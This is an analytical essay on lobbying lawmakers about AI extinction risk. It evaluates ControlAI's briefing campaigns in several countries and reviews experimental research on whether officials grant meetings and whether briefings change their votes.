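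Fewer lawmakers go beyond a signature. By April 2026, Miotti and colleagues had counted 21 public declarations in Britain, such as speeches and articles, in which a lawmaker they had briefed referred to AI extinction risk or to preventing superintelligence. Some lawmakers may have made more than one, so the declarations came from at most about one in seven of those briefed.

About three full-time staff did this work over 16 months, or about four person-years. Each person averaged roughly 40 meetings and 31 signatures a year. That is less than one meeting a week, so although the emails may take almost no time, the follow-up, preparation and meetings take most of a small team's time.

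### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient, and that giving it more money was among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. They disclose a conflict of interest. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on a draft.

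The table uses their figures for each campaign. The last column is the yearly rate divided by their estimate of how many staff worked on Parliament.

| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters | Time | Per year | Per year for each parliamentary staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on AI regulation | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
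| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a Commons motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters against net zero policies | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |
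| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups on development | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Promised to vote with the climate in mind | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Not comparable | Not comparable |

ControlAI's claim to be fast is better supported than its claim to be efficient. Zero Hour, which lgonza considers the closest match to ControlAI, had one or two people working on Parliament. It won more supporters per person than ControlAI did if it had one, and fewer if it had two.

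The ranking also depends on which politicians are counted. ControlAI's total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, and only about half of the other 93 are MPs. ControlAI recruited around 35 MPs a year, compared with 35 for Zero Hour and 87 for the People's Pledge. Its yearly rate per parliamentary staff member falls to about 12 MPs, which is lower than either of the other campaigns' rates. Peers can question ministers and amend bills, but they don't face voters, so signing a controversial statement may be less risky for them.

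ControlAI did have a harder start than most. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and polls already showed 61% support for a referendum. Zero Hour began after Parliament had adopted a net zero target. ControlAI had no famous supporters or insider founders at the start, and lgonza found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before the campaign began. But the comparison covers ControlAI's first 16 months and the older campaigns' whole lives. Campaigns tend to sign up the most willing people first, so averaging over their whole lives makes the older campaigns look slower.

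The biggest weakness is how much the pledges differ. An MP who backs a particular bill can expect questions about its details, while signing a Commons motion only adds a name to a list that few people read. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as high in commitment. That seems right for the mention of extinction but less so for the rest, since the statement names no bill and asks the government to do something it had already promised, so a Labour MP could sign it without opposing the party's stated policy.

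To see how much a signature means, one commenter on Alfour's *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* searched the web for what five randomly chosen MPs who had signed had said about AI. Ben Lake had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres' effect on the climate. The sample is tiny and a web search misses private work, but the result suggests that many signatories support the campaign without making it a priority.

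### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI's work abroad is a better test of whether the method depends on particular people. In Canada, one staff member with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. Miotti and colleagues say this person held more meetings with representatives in February 2026 than any other lobbyist or advocate in the country. The meetings also helped bring about parliamentary hearings on AI risk. The staff member had met 100 lawmakers by May and presumably more by August, when more than 30 Canadian lawmakers supported the campaign. At most about three in ten had therefore signed up, close to the British rate in the first months, though the Canadian effort had the advantage of citing British supporters from the start.

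ControlAI also has one staff member in Germany, but has published much less about its results there. Andrea reports that the combined number of lawmakers it had briefed in Canada and Germany rose from about 50 to over 100 in two months early in 2026. Across all four countries, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March and more than 400 by August.

Progress in the United States has been slower, at least with the politicians themselves. By spring 2026, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress (about 3%) and more than 90 congressional offices (about 17%) with little more than one staff member. Miotti and colleagues say this took five months, while lgonza says nine. ControlAI met roughly one member for every five offices in Washington, whereas nine in ten of García Martínez's first briefings in Britain were with a parliamentarian.

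Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress, enough in principle to meet every member within three to six months. Each person would have to meet about 30 members, or 5 to 10 a month. The existing team managed between two and four, depending on which of the two time spans is right. The plan therefore assumes that new staff will do better than the people who started the work. The new staff might do so because they would have a tested briefing and a list of foreign supporters to show, but Miotti and colleagues admit they don't know how often the staff would meet members rather than aides.

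ControlAI also sees value in contacts. With $500 million a year, Miotti and colleagues would hire advocates "with very strong pre-existing networks". They also ask readers to introduce them to wealthy donors, because a warm introduction "goes much further than a cold email from us". They argue for cold outreach to politicians because a group without contacts can start immediately and build relationships as it goes.

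### Is Washington still as open as it was in 2023?

Orpheus's meetings in May and June 2023 show how easy cold outreach could be at the right moment. Orpheus had done little policy work before. Orpheus had consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance, most of whom thought talking to Congress was important but were unsure how to do it. One fairly prominent person told Orpheus not to go, and an advocate who needed that person's introduction would not have gone.

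Orpheus sent a short mass email to congressional staff who worked on technology. It introduced the Center for AI Safety in a line or two and mentioned that Orpheus was preparing a response to a government consultation on AI accountability. Many of the junior staff who agreed to meet were eager to learn about AI and began with basic questions, such as what a large language model is.

The meetings produced few strong allies. About one office in ten was considering introducing AI legislation or taking a leading part in someone else's. Orpheus counted roughly four staff members who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with a bill, or 6 to 8% of the 50 to 70 meetings. Many others seemed worried but had no plans to act, and were glad that someone else was acting. ControlAI's success rate was much higher, at 48.5%, but it counted signatures, while Orpheus counted people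 who might do substantial work.

Everyone received a follow-up when the consultation response was finished, and the most interested staff got a personal message. A minority kept sending questions, introduced colleagues or asked to work together. Orpheus thinks most of the trip's value came from finding those few people. It may be worth holding 50 meetings to find four allies whom nobody could have named in advance.

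Even then, Orpheus doubted that the opportunity would last. AI was fashionable, few people in Congress knew much about it and most offices had not made up their minds. By the end of 2026 many more members had spoken publicly about catastrophic risk, so an advocate can no longer count on being the first to explain it. Companies are also competing harder for attention. Mass_Driver, whom García Martínez quotes, counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Technology companies and investors then put as much as $200 million into two political funds for the 2026 elections, to unseat politicians they thought did not support AI development enough.

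ControlAI's record suggests that offices still accept meetings, though perhaps less readily. Orpheus averaged 25 to 35 meetings a month. ControlAI reached between 10 and 18 new offices a month with about one person, depending on how long the work took. The two efforts differed too much for these figures to prove that offices had become less open. Orpheus presented loss of control as one danger among several, while ControlAI leads with extinction and wants a ban. ControlAI also spent time meeting members themselves.

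The next Congress may offer another opportunity for cold outreach. AP reports that Democrats will have a new chance to regulate AI when they take control in January 2027, perhaps with help from sceptical Republicans, although President Trump opposes anything that might slow the industry. New members will be hiring staff, and some of them will know little about AI. Offices that have already heard warnings about AI risk will probably want something more specific. Many of the staff Orpheus met in 2023 asked for draft legislation, which Orpheus did not have. Miotti says ControlAI has now sent a draft bill to offices in both parties.

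## Response rates: what experiments show about who gets a meeting

ControlAI's figures show how many British lawmakers it met, but not whether those lawmakers would have been more willing to meet someone else. Researchers can test this by sending the same message to many offices and randomly changing one detail, such as the sender's name. With enough offices, a large difference in responses between the versions probably comes from that detail. Political scientists have run dozens of these experiments since 2007. Almost all measure the response rate (the share of messages that get a reply), and very few measure the meeting rate.

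### How often officials reply

*How Responsive are Political Elites?* (Costa, 2017) pooled 41 experiments, mostly in the United States, in which researchers sent officials messages from constituents. On average, officials answered 53% of the messages, with rates ranging from 19% in a study of US state legislators to 79% in a German study. Costa left out a Swedish experiment in which almost every official replied, because Swedish law obliges them to. In the 19 experiments where researchers also judged the quality of replies, about 45% of messages got a friendly or helpful one.

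Costa then looked for reasons the rates differed so much. Elected officials answered about 18 percentage points less often than unelected ones, and officials answered senders from ethnic minorities about 9 points less often than other senders. In another version of the analysis, these gaps were 33 and 5 points, so their direction is more certain than their size. Because 34 of the 41 experiments involved elected officials, their average response rate is probably around 50%, only a little below the overall figure.

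Newer experiments cover other countries and the traits of legislators. In *How political and social constituent traits affect the responsiveness of legislators*, fictitious citizens asked legislators in Germany, Britain and the Netherlands about their priorities in the COVID-19 pandemic. Legislators were slightly more responsive to supporters of their own party, and the citizen's social class also made a small difference. Ethnicity made no difference, so the penalty Costa found for minority senders may not hold everywhere. PoliSciData's *Women Legislators Outperform Men in Responsiveness Despite Higher Policy Activity* reports that women were more responsive than men in a test of 6,000 US state legislators.

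In *Legislator Responsiveness to Racialized Constituencies in Mexico*, Múzquiz and Alcocer (2025) wrote to all 626 of Mexico's federal legislators as Indigenous, Mestiza or white constituents. In *Does (Non-)Localness Affect MPs’ Levels of Responsiveness?*, Bolet and Campbell (2024) studied whether British MPs with local roots treat their constituents differently. All of these experiments concern ordinary residents who write to their representatives, so they don't test what happens when a campaigner from somewhere else asks for a meeting.

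### Why a reply says little about a meeting

In 34 of Costa's 41 experiments, the sender wanted help, such as finding out how to vote. An aide can answer that in a few minutes, often with standard text, and the reply pleases a voter without committing the office to anything. An advocate who wants half an hour to discuss human extinction is asking for much more of the office's time, on a subject where the member may not have a position. Often the advocate can't vote for the member either. A polite refusal also counts as a reply, so a response rate of 53% is compatible with almost any meeting rate.

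Costa's results don't settle whether officials are less willing to answer policy questions than requests for help. An early experiment had found that they were, and many researchers have avoided policy questions since. Across all the experiments, Costa found almost no difference in response rates between the two. But only seven experiments used policy questions, so Costa could easily have missed a gap of 10 percentage points in either direction, and an alternative analysis found that the response rate was 25 points higher for requests for help.

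Response rates from sales emails are an even worse guide to how a legislature will respond. Companies that sell email software often publish the rates their customers get from cold emails. But a sales team picks people who might want the product and can afford it, and it can write to tens of thousands of them. If one in a hundred buys, the campaign may well make a profit. An advocate has a fixed list of legislators and can't replace the ones who lose patience. Also, the person who opens the email in a legislator's office usually can't agree to a meeting alone.

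Congressional inboxes are also unusually full. The Sunlight Foundation's *Survey says* (2012) reported that the average congressional staffer got 134 emails a day, that one got 1,400, and that only 18% of staffers said they read all of theirs. The volume has probably grown since then. But congressional offices have more reason to answer voters than a company's purchasing manager has to answer salespeople. The sales figures could therefore be too high or too low for Congress, depending on who is writing.

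### The same meeting request from constituents and donors

Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, measured meetings directly. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal US group with about 3.5 million members, which wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO approached every House member of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. The party was presumably the Democrats, since CREDO's email mentioned what the representative's "base" wanted. In each district, CREDO first found about a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting.

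Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three, matching them on the member's ideology, environmental voting record, years in Congress and a few other characteristics. They randomly chose one office in each group to be told that the visitors were donors. The other two were told only that the visitors were constituents. After dropping one office because CREDO had sent it an email meant for another member, they had 191 offices, 64 in the donor group and 127 in the constituent group.

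CREDO then emailed each office's scheduler to ask for 30 minutes with the member, in person or by phone. If the member was unavailable, the visitors would accept the chief of staff, a legislative assistant or the local district director. The emails differed only in whether they called the visitors "local campaign donors" or "local constituents". All the visitors were both, so the experiment changed only what the office knew about them. The donor version did not name anyone or say that the visitors had given money to that member.

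If an office had not answered after three business days, CREDO sent a single reminder. It made no phone calls, and its staff answered questions from a script so that they would treat both groups alike. An office that had not responded within three weeks counted as a refusal. Two people then classified the official each office had offered, without knowing which email the office had received.

| Most senior person the office offered | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
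|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Other local staff | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| No meeting | 56.7% | 51.6% |

The meeting rate was therefore 43.3% for constituents and 48.4% for donors. The article's text mistakenly reports the shares of offices that did not schedule a meeting (56.7% and 51.6%) as the shares that did, which makes constituents look more successful than donors. TIME reported that 86 offices agreed to meet, which matches the table (55 in the constituent group and 31 in the donor group). The Sunlight Foundation's interview with Kalla and Broockman, *Does money buy access in Washington?* (2014), also assumes that most offices in both groups turned the meeting down.

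### What the donor label changed

A member of Congress or a chief of staff agreed to see the donor groups at 8 of 64 offices (12.5%), but the constituent groups at only 3 of 127 (2.4%). These counts are small, but chance alone would produce such a large gap less than 1% of the time. When legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff are included, the rates rise to 18.8% for donor groups and 5.5% for constituent groups.

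Telling offices that the visitors were donors changed the rank of the person they met but had no clear effect on whether they got a meeting. The overall meeting rate differed by only 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But 191 offices are too few to rule out an effect. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that the meeting rate for donors could be anywhere from 10 points lower to 20 points higher.

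This is probably the best experimental evidence in favour of contacting officials directly. CREDO sent each office at most two emails and had no one to vouch for the visitors, yet it got its constituents a meeting at more than four in ten offices. Kalla and Broockman think phone calls or visits would have secured more. However, 48 of the 55 meetings for constituents were with legislative assistants, district directors or other local staff, and the local staff rarely work on policy. Advocates apparently don't need connections to brief an aide, but who they are seems to matter much more if they need to meet someone who can commit the office.

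AI campaigners should also expect a lower meeting rate than CREDO's. CREDO's visitors lived in the district, seemed to belong to the member's own political base and wanted the member to cosponsor a bill, which is a routine request. A researcher from another state who wants to talk about loss of control has none of these advantages. The experiment can't show how much being local helped, because every office heard from local people.

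The result also doesn't show what a warm introduction would do. Kalla and Broockman suggest that an office might send someone senior to meet donors because the member hopes for money, or assumes that donors know more about policy, feel more strongly or reflect the views of party activists. If the hope of money explains the result, we can learn little from it about intermediaries, who offer officials a reliable judgement instead. If offices took the word "donors" as a sign that the visitors were serious and well informed, a recommendation from a trusted colleague might have a similar effect.

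Other experiments have found no general advantage for donors. In *A Foot in the Door* (2000), Chin, Bond and Geva gave congressional staff meeting requests from either constituents or political action committees, which raise money for campaigns. Staff did not favor the committees. In a May 2019 experiment, researchers emailed a council member in each of 1,392 municipalities in California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, asking for every email the member had received in the past week. Some senders called themselves frequent voters and others political donors. Donors were about one percentage point less likely to get a reply, a difference well within the range of chance.

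The wording of these requests to councils mattered more than the sender's identity. When the request cited the state's open-records law, set a deadline and mentioned a lawyer, the response rate rose by about 9 percentage points and the share of councils that handed over the requested emails rose by about 5. This is weak evidence against Kalla and Broockman, because a clerk can supply public records without using any of a politician's time, and the law usually requires councils to supply them. But the result suggests that donors don't get better treatment in everything they ask for.

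### What congressional staff say they would do

In *More than Mere Access*, Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2022) asked 436 congressional staffers how they would respond to an imaginary visitor. Each staffer read about one request, with three details varied at random. The visitor was a constituent, a donor to the member's campaign, a lobbyist for a large business or a lobbyist for a consumer group. The visitor wanted the office to propose a bill or to stop one, and offered local polling, their own analysis, or research from a centre-left or centre-right think tank.

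*Outsourced Congress* (Furnas 2020), an earlier account of the same experiment, gives the detailed results. About 70% of the staffers said they would be very or somewhat likely to take the meeting. Of those, 49% said they would probably use the visitor's information when preparing recommendations for their boss, and 29% of that smaller group said they would probably recommend siding with the visitor. Only 43 of the 436 staffers, about one in ten, gave a favourable answer at all three steps. That share is low partly because the description never said what the bill was about, so most staffers said they were neither likely nor unlikely to take the visitor's side.

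These are predictions, and they look optimistic. Only about 45% of offices agreed to CREDO's real request, even though its visitors had the advantage of being local. Saying yes in the survey did not commit staffers to anything, and only 5.2% of those invited took part. Writing for the Dreier Roundtable at Claremont McKenna College, one of the survey's designers explains that offices agree so readily because it is easy to give a constituent 15 or 30 minutes and send them away feeling heard, whether or not the legislator then does anything.

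In Furnas and colleagues' experiment, donors and lobbyists were no more likely than constituents to get a meeting. Staffers in Democratic offices were less willing to meet donors, and staffers in general were less willing to use information from them. Furnas warns that staffers may not want to admit to favouring donors, so the result is somewhat suspect. It conflicts less with Kalla and Broockman's result than it seems to, because neither experiment found a clear difference in the chance of getting a meeting. Kalla and Broockman found a difference in who from the office attended, while Furnas and colleagues asked staffers only whether they would attend themselves.

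The source of the visitor's evidence had no measurable effect on whether staffers would take the meeting, but it did affect whether they later recommended siding with the visitor. Staffers in Democratic offices were more likely to do so if the visitor brought research from a centre-left think tank, and less likely if the think tank was centre-right. In Republican offices the pattern reversed. Compared with local polling, research from a think tank on the opposing side reduced support for the visitor about twice as much as research from one on the office's own side increased it. In a further experiment by Furnas in 2019, staffers chose between two imaginary policy papers and tended to prefer the one from the think tank closer to their own views, whatever policy it contained.

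These experiments are the closest thing to a test of what a validator does in Congress, because the think tank in them acts as one. They suggest that advocates should choose a validator for each office separately, since the wrong validator can do more harm than the right one does good. An advocate who doesn't know an office's leanings might be better off bringing a poll of the member's voters. Staffers were also somewhat more willing to recommend stopping a bill than proposing one, which is a disadvantage for campaigners who want new AI laws but could help them oppose a bill that would weaken existing ones.

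### The missing trial of introductions

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly varied whether an official heard about an advocate through someone they know. The studies of lobbyists' revenue don't isolate the effect of an introduction. Advocates on both sides of the argument about introductions therefore rely on case histories and their own experience.

Researchers have come closer in studies of the job market. *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (Rajkumar et al., 2022) uses experiments on more than 20 million LinkedIn users. Over five years, LinkedIn had randomly varied the algorithm that suggests new contacts, so some users gained more weak ties than others. Moderately weak ties led to more job moves than strong ones, as Granovetter would have predicted, although the weakest ties, judged by mutual contacts, helped less. But the experiments changed whom people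 knew and did not test the effect of a recommendation.

In *The Value of Reference Letters* (2020), Abel, Burger and Piraino sent South African employers job applications with and without a letter from a former employer. The letter raised callbacks by about 60%. The employers did not usually know the letter's writer, so this was not a warm introduction. Employers with a vacancy also have to choose somebody, whereas an official can turn down every request about AI.

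A group such as ControlAI could run the missing trial on legislators. It would first list the offices where an intermediary knows the member or a senior aide, has checked the group's work and is willing to recommend it. It would then pair similar offices, ideally ones the same intermediary knows, and toss a coin to decide which office in each pair gets the introduction. The intermediary would forward the group's request for a meeting to that office and add two sentences of support. The other office would get the same request directly from the group, with no mention of the intermediary. Both would get one reminder after the same number of days.

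After six weeks, someone who did not know which offices had received an introduction would record the replies, the meetings and the rank of each person who attended. The group could then use the remaining introductions at the offices that had received a cold email, so the trial would only delay them. A larger trial could add a third group of offices, where the advocate writes directly but mentions, with permission, that a mutual contact suggested getting in touch. That would show whether the intermediary has to make the introduction or whether mentioning their name is enough.

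The main obstacle is the number of offices. Suppose that 10% of offices grant a meeting after a cold email, which is close to ControlAI's estimated rate in Britain, and that an introduction doubles this to 20%. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of offices needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196

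The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial would need almost 400 offices in total, and the House has only 435 members. The number of offices needed would be very different for other effects.

| Outcome | Cold email | Introduction | Offices needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any meeting | 10% | 20% | 196 |
| Any meeting | 10% | 15% | 682 |
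| Any meeting | 45% | 55% | 388 |
| Meeting with the member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 102 |

If an introduction raised the meeting rate only from 10% to 15%, a trial covering every office in Congress would be too small to detect the effect. But if introductions work as the donor label did and mainly change who attends, about 200 offices in total could be enough. Organisers should therefore record the rank of whoever attends each meeting and choose this as the main outcome in advance. They could also enlarge the trial by including other legislatures, such as those of Britain and Canada, which have hundreds more members.

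Even a trial with 200 offices would need many intermediaries. If one person recommended the same group to 100 offices, they would start to look careless, and the trial would measure the value of an indiscriminate recommendation. A better design would recruit 50 people who each know about four offices and have each of them introduce the group to two of those offices during the trial. The result would apply only to offices where the group has a suitable contact, and those offices may be friendlier to begin with.

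A trial of this kind is probably impossible with national-security officials. Few people hold the senior posts, and many of them work together, so an introduction to one could easily affect how the others respond. Results from legislators would be the nearest substitute, but legislators, unlike most national-security officials, have to please voters.

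## Whether meetings change what officials believe and do

The experiments on meeting requests measure only whether an office agrees to meet, not whether the meeting changes the official's views or actions. Several teams have tested whether briefings do this by briefing randomly chosen politicians and comparing their actions with those of other politicians. None of these trials concerned AI, and most dealt with subjects that few politicians had strong reasons to resist.

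### Briefings that changed decisions

In Brazil, a 45-minute talk led some mayors to adopt a new policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with a national association of municipalities that was holding a convention in the capital. They randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study to a session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described the letters and the trials showing that they work, and gave the mayors a printed summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came. When the team surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending reminder letters. Attending the session raised the rate by 10 percentage points.

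That figure applies to mayors who chose to attend. Among everyone invited, the gain was about 4 percentage points, or some 33 extra municipalities from 881 invitations. Conditions were also favourable because the letters cost little, a mayor could order them without persuading a parliament, and the invitation came from an organisation the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation, with no research behind it, might have worked as well. Officials who have just heard about loss of control have no equally simple action to take.

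To measure beliefs directly, the same team asked 764 municipal officials to predict how much a programme for young children would help, then showed some of them the result of a real study. On average, officials who saw it moved their predictions towards the result, and they moved further when the study was large. About a quarter did not change their predictions.

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports a 2019 trial that randomly assigned 96 US congressional offices either to a programme that introduced them to researchers or to a control group that received only publicly available research. Programme staff asked each office what it needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers in that field whom they had trained to work with Congress. The staff chose researchers to suit each office rather than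 assigning them at random.

Over the next six months, the two groups were about equally likely to introduce child and family bills. But about 23% more of the offices in the programme introduced bills that drew on research. Their staff also rated research 7% higher for understanding issues, though no higher as a direct basis for developing policy. The programme did no lobbying, so the trial shows that outsiders can change how offices write bills they already want, but not that they can change which bills offices want. The result fits Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as help.

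The closest test of an ordinary briefing comes from a state legislature in the southern United States. For *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer worked there as an intern for a bipartisan group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. Zelizer met 76 legislators individually and briefed each on four bills chosen at random from a list of 16. Legislators were about 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill if Zelizer had briefed them on it, a rise of roughly 5 percentage points.

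Most of the briefings presented the bill favorably. One bill contained a drafting error, which Zelizer pointed out, and legislators who heard about it became less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. They were apparently using the information, not just being agreeable to a visitor.

### How a briefing spreads to colleagues

Most legislators in that state shared an office suite with one or two others, so Zelizer could measure whether briefing one legislator changed what an officemate did. The analysis combined the first experiment with a second one a year later. Legislators cosponsored 10.4% of the bills on which neither they nor an officemate had received a briefing.

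| Who received the briefing | Estimated rise in cosponsorship |
|---|---|
| Only the legislator | 4.5 percentage points |
| Only an officemate | 3.5 points |
| Both | 11.8 points |

The effect on officemates was almost 80% as large as the effect on the legislators who were briefed. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer 2019) reports that legislators began to respond to their own briefings around weeks 8 and 9 of the session, and their officemates followed in weeks 10 to 12. The legislators may have talked to their officemates about the bill, or the officemates may have noticed who was supporting it.

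Something similar seems to happen in Congress. The Niskanen Center describes research by the political scientist Christian Fong, who found that when members join a new committee mid-term, their usual allies start to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. This is presumably because the new committee members now know more about those subjects.

These results make García Martínez's account of support spreading through the British Parliament more believable, and they mean that counting the people an advocate has met may understate the effect of the meetings. But legislators in Zelizer's study chose their officemates, who tended to be friends from the same party, so influence between more distant colleagues is probably weaker. Officemates also had an effect of 8.6 points on bills that reached the floor, but almost none (0.3 points) on bills that died in committee. Legislators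 seem to look to a colleague when they have to vote, and most AI bills in Congress have never reached the floor.

### Lobbyists who changed nothing

Lobbyists did much worse in the four experiments reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023). Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran them between 2016 and 2018 with three lobbyists who all had good relationships in the legislature, and found no increase in support from lobbying in any of the four.

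The first experiment took place in the southern legislature and also supplied part of Zelizer's data on officemates, so the two sets of findings are not independent. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some legislators, and a staffer for the veterans' group gave others the same information, both in person. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills that the veteran had covered with them, 26.7% of those that the staffer had covered and 16.3% of the rest.

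Camp and colleagues conclude that staffers may be more credible than outside advocates, but the raw figures exaggerate the difference because the staffer happened to cover more of the popular bills. After adjusting for this, they estimate that the staffer raised support by 4 points and the campaigner lowered it by about 1, though either effect could be zero. The gap of about 5 points between them could also be due to chance, so this experiment is only weak evidence that the messenger mattered.

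The other three experiments took place in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges wrote to roughly 200 legislators about education funding. In two of them, the lobbyists emailed every legislator asking for a supportive tweet and also sent a random selection a page of research. Legislators tweeted slightly less often when they had the research, in 1.4% of cases against 2.9% in the first year and 2.4% against 3.4% in the second. In the last experiment, the control group heard nothing from the lobbyist, and nobody in either group tweeted.

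Camp and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments by others. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill. In the other, lobbyists changed legislators' positions by talking to their staff over dinner, but not by talking to staff in the capitol building. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), a non-experimental study, used campaign contributions as a stand-in for contact with lobbyists and estimated that lobbying has a modest influence on votes in Congress.

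### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is who delivered the information, though the one direct comparison is weak. In the trials that worked, it came from a legislative caucus, an association of mayors or a university programme that did no lobbying. A college that asks for more money for colleges stands to gain from the answer. Camp and colleagues note that, in one standard theory of lobbying, legislators mostly ignore people whose goals they consider extreme. Many offices would see a group that wants to ban superintelligence that way. Such a group might do better to brief a committee's own staff or the legislature's research service, and let them advise the members.

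The timing also differed. The lobbyists Camp and colleagues studied arrived when the bills were largely finished. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, before a bill's contents are settled. The researchers Crowley and colleagues studied arrived before the offices had written their bills. Advocates of AI regulation are mostly working at this early stage, which is in their favour.

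An average can also hide opposite reactions. Zelizer's briefings had the most effect on legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, and the same message may attract some legislators and put others off. A count of signatures, such as ControlAI's, can't show whether any MP left a briefing less willing to support AI regulation.

Camp and colleagues give a more general reason to expect null results. Parties, voters, donors, journalists and lobbyists all try to influence the same legislators, and they can't all have large effects. Most attempts to persuade a politician must therefore fail, including many by skilled persuaders.

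### Constituents as messengers

Politicians seem to respond more strongly to constituents. In Michigan, Bergan and Cole randomly chose which state legislators would get phone calls from constituents asking them to support a certain bill. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that the calls increased support by 11 to 12%, regardless of the legislator's party or how competitive the district was. In an earlier New Hampshire experiment, described in Bergan's *Contacting your legislator?*, emails from constituents in favour of smoke-free workplaces raised legislators' support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points.

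These effects came from few messages. *Writing Your Representatives*, which argues that more people should write to politicians, reports an average of about three emails per legislator in New Hampshire. Michigan legislators were each due to get 22, 33 or 65 calls, but the experiment was too small to show whether more calls worked better.

Three emails count for more in New Hampshire than almost anywhere else, because a member of its lower house represents about 3,300 people, compared with roughly 760,000 for a member of the US House. A member of Congress would need to receive nearly 700 emails to hear from the same share of the district. Both experiments also concerned ordinary bills on which legislators were about to vote, whereas a constituent who writes about superintelligence often has no such vote to point to.

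ControlAI's supporters in Britain sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced 5 to 10 signatures on a statement about extinction, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If all the emails had gone to MPs, each MP would have received about 15 on average, and around 1% of MPs would have signed as a result. That is far below the effects in Michigan and New Hampshire, though the estimate has no control group and leaves out other possible benefits, such as that the emails might have made an MP more willing to meet ControlAI. Signing such a statement is probably harder for a politician than voting for a smoking ban that is already on the agenda.

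The way people write may explain part of the gap. Volunteers interviewed ten current and former congressional staff, who broadly agreed that contacting Congress can work. Staff prefer messages that constituents write themselves and tend to discount form letters, because effort suggests that the writer cares. An online tool that makes an email quick to send may therefore make it easier to ignore. In a separate survey, about 70% of congressional offices said that fewer than 50 personal messages could be enough to make an undecided member consider doing what the writers asked, though this shows only what staff think would happen.

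Some campaigners ask constituents to visit congressional offices. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, written for people with no experience of politics, says that a meeting with an office can give a constituent "a massive, outsized impact". The experiments don't support so strong a claim, since they tested emails and calls, and CREDO's study measured only whether constituents got a meeting. The guide tells readers to expect to meet staff, to ask for something specific such as support for a named bill, and to send thanks straight away. It also advises them to write again after two weeks and seek another meeting after four or more.

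Constituents could also seem more credible than professional advocates, whom an office may suspect of exaggerating. A worried parent from the district has less obvious reason to exaggerate. Bergan warns that policymakers can discount opposing views, so constituents may still face resistance from a politician who already disagrees. An AI researcher who lives in the district could have both local standing and technical knowledge, but nobody seems to have tested how well that combination works.

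### Does repetition do the work?

The insider strategy's argument for repeated messages from different people rests partly on research by Broockman and Kalla, who also ran the donor experiment. They found that ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is small compared with how much attitudes vary among voters. If one of the best-tested forms of persuasion does so little, a short meeting with a distracted chief of staff should do no better.

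Even an effect of 0.08 standard deviations could matter in a legislature. If attitudes follow a bell curve and half of a group supports a policy, a shift of that size raises support from 50% to about 53%. If only 10% support it to begin with, support rises to about 11.5%. Gaining three supporters per hundred conversations is a slow way to win a national election, but in the House of Commons the same gain would be about 20 MPs.

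Politicians also seem to have shifted more than voters. In Zelizer's study, a briefing raised cosponsorship from 10.4% to 14.9%, which converts in the same way to a shift of about 0.22 standard deviations. The session for Brazilian mayors corresponds to about 0.27. The comparison is rough because the doorstep study measured attitudes and the other two measured actions, but it gives no reason to think that meeting an official must achieve less than talking to a voter.

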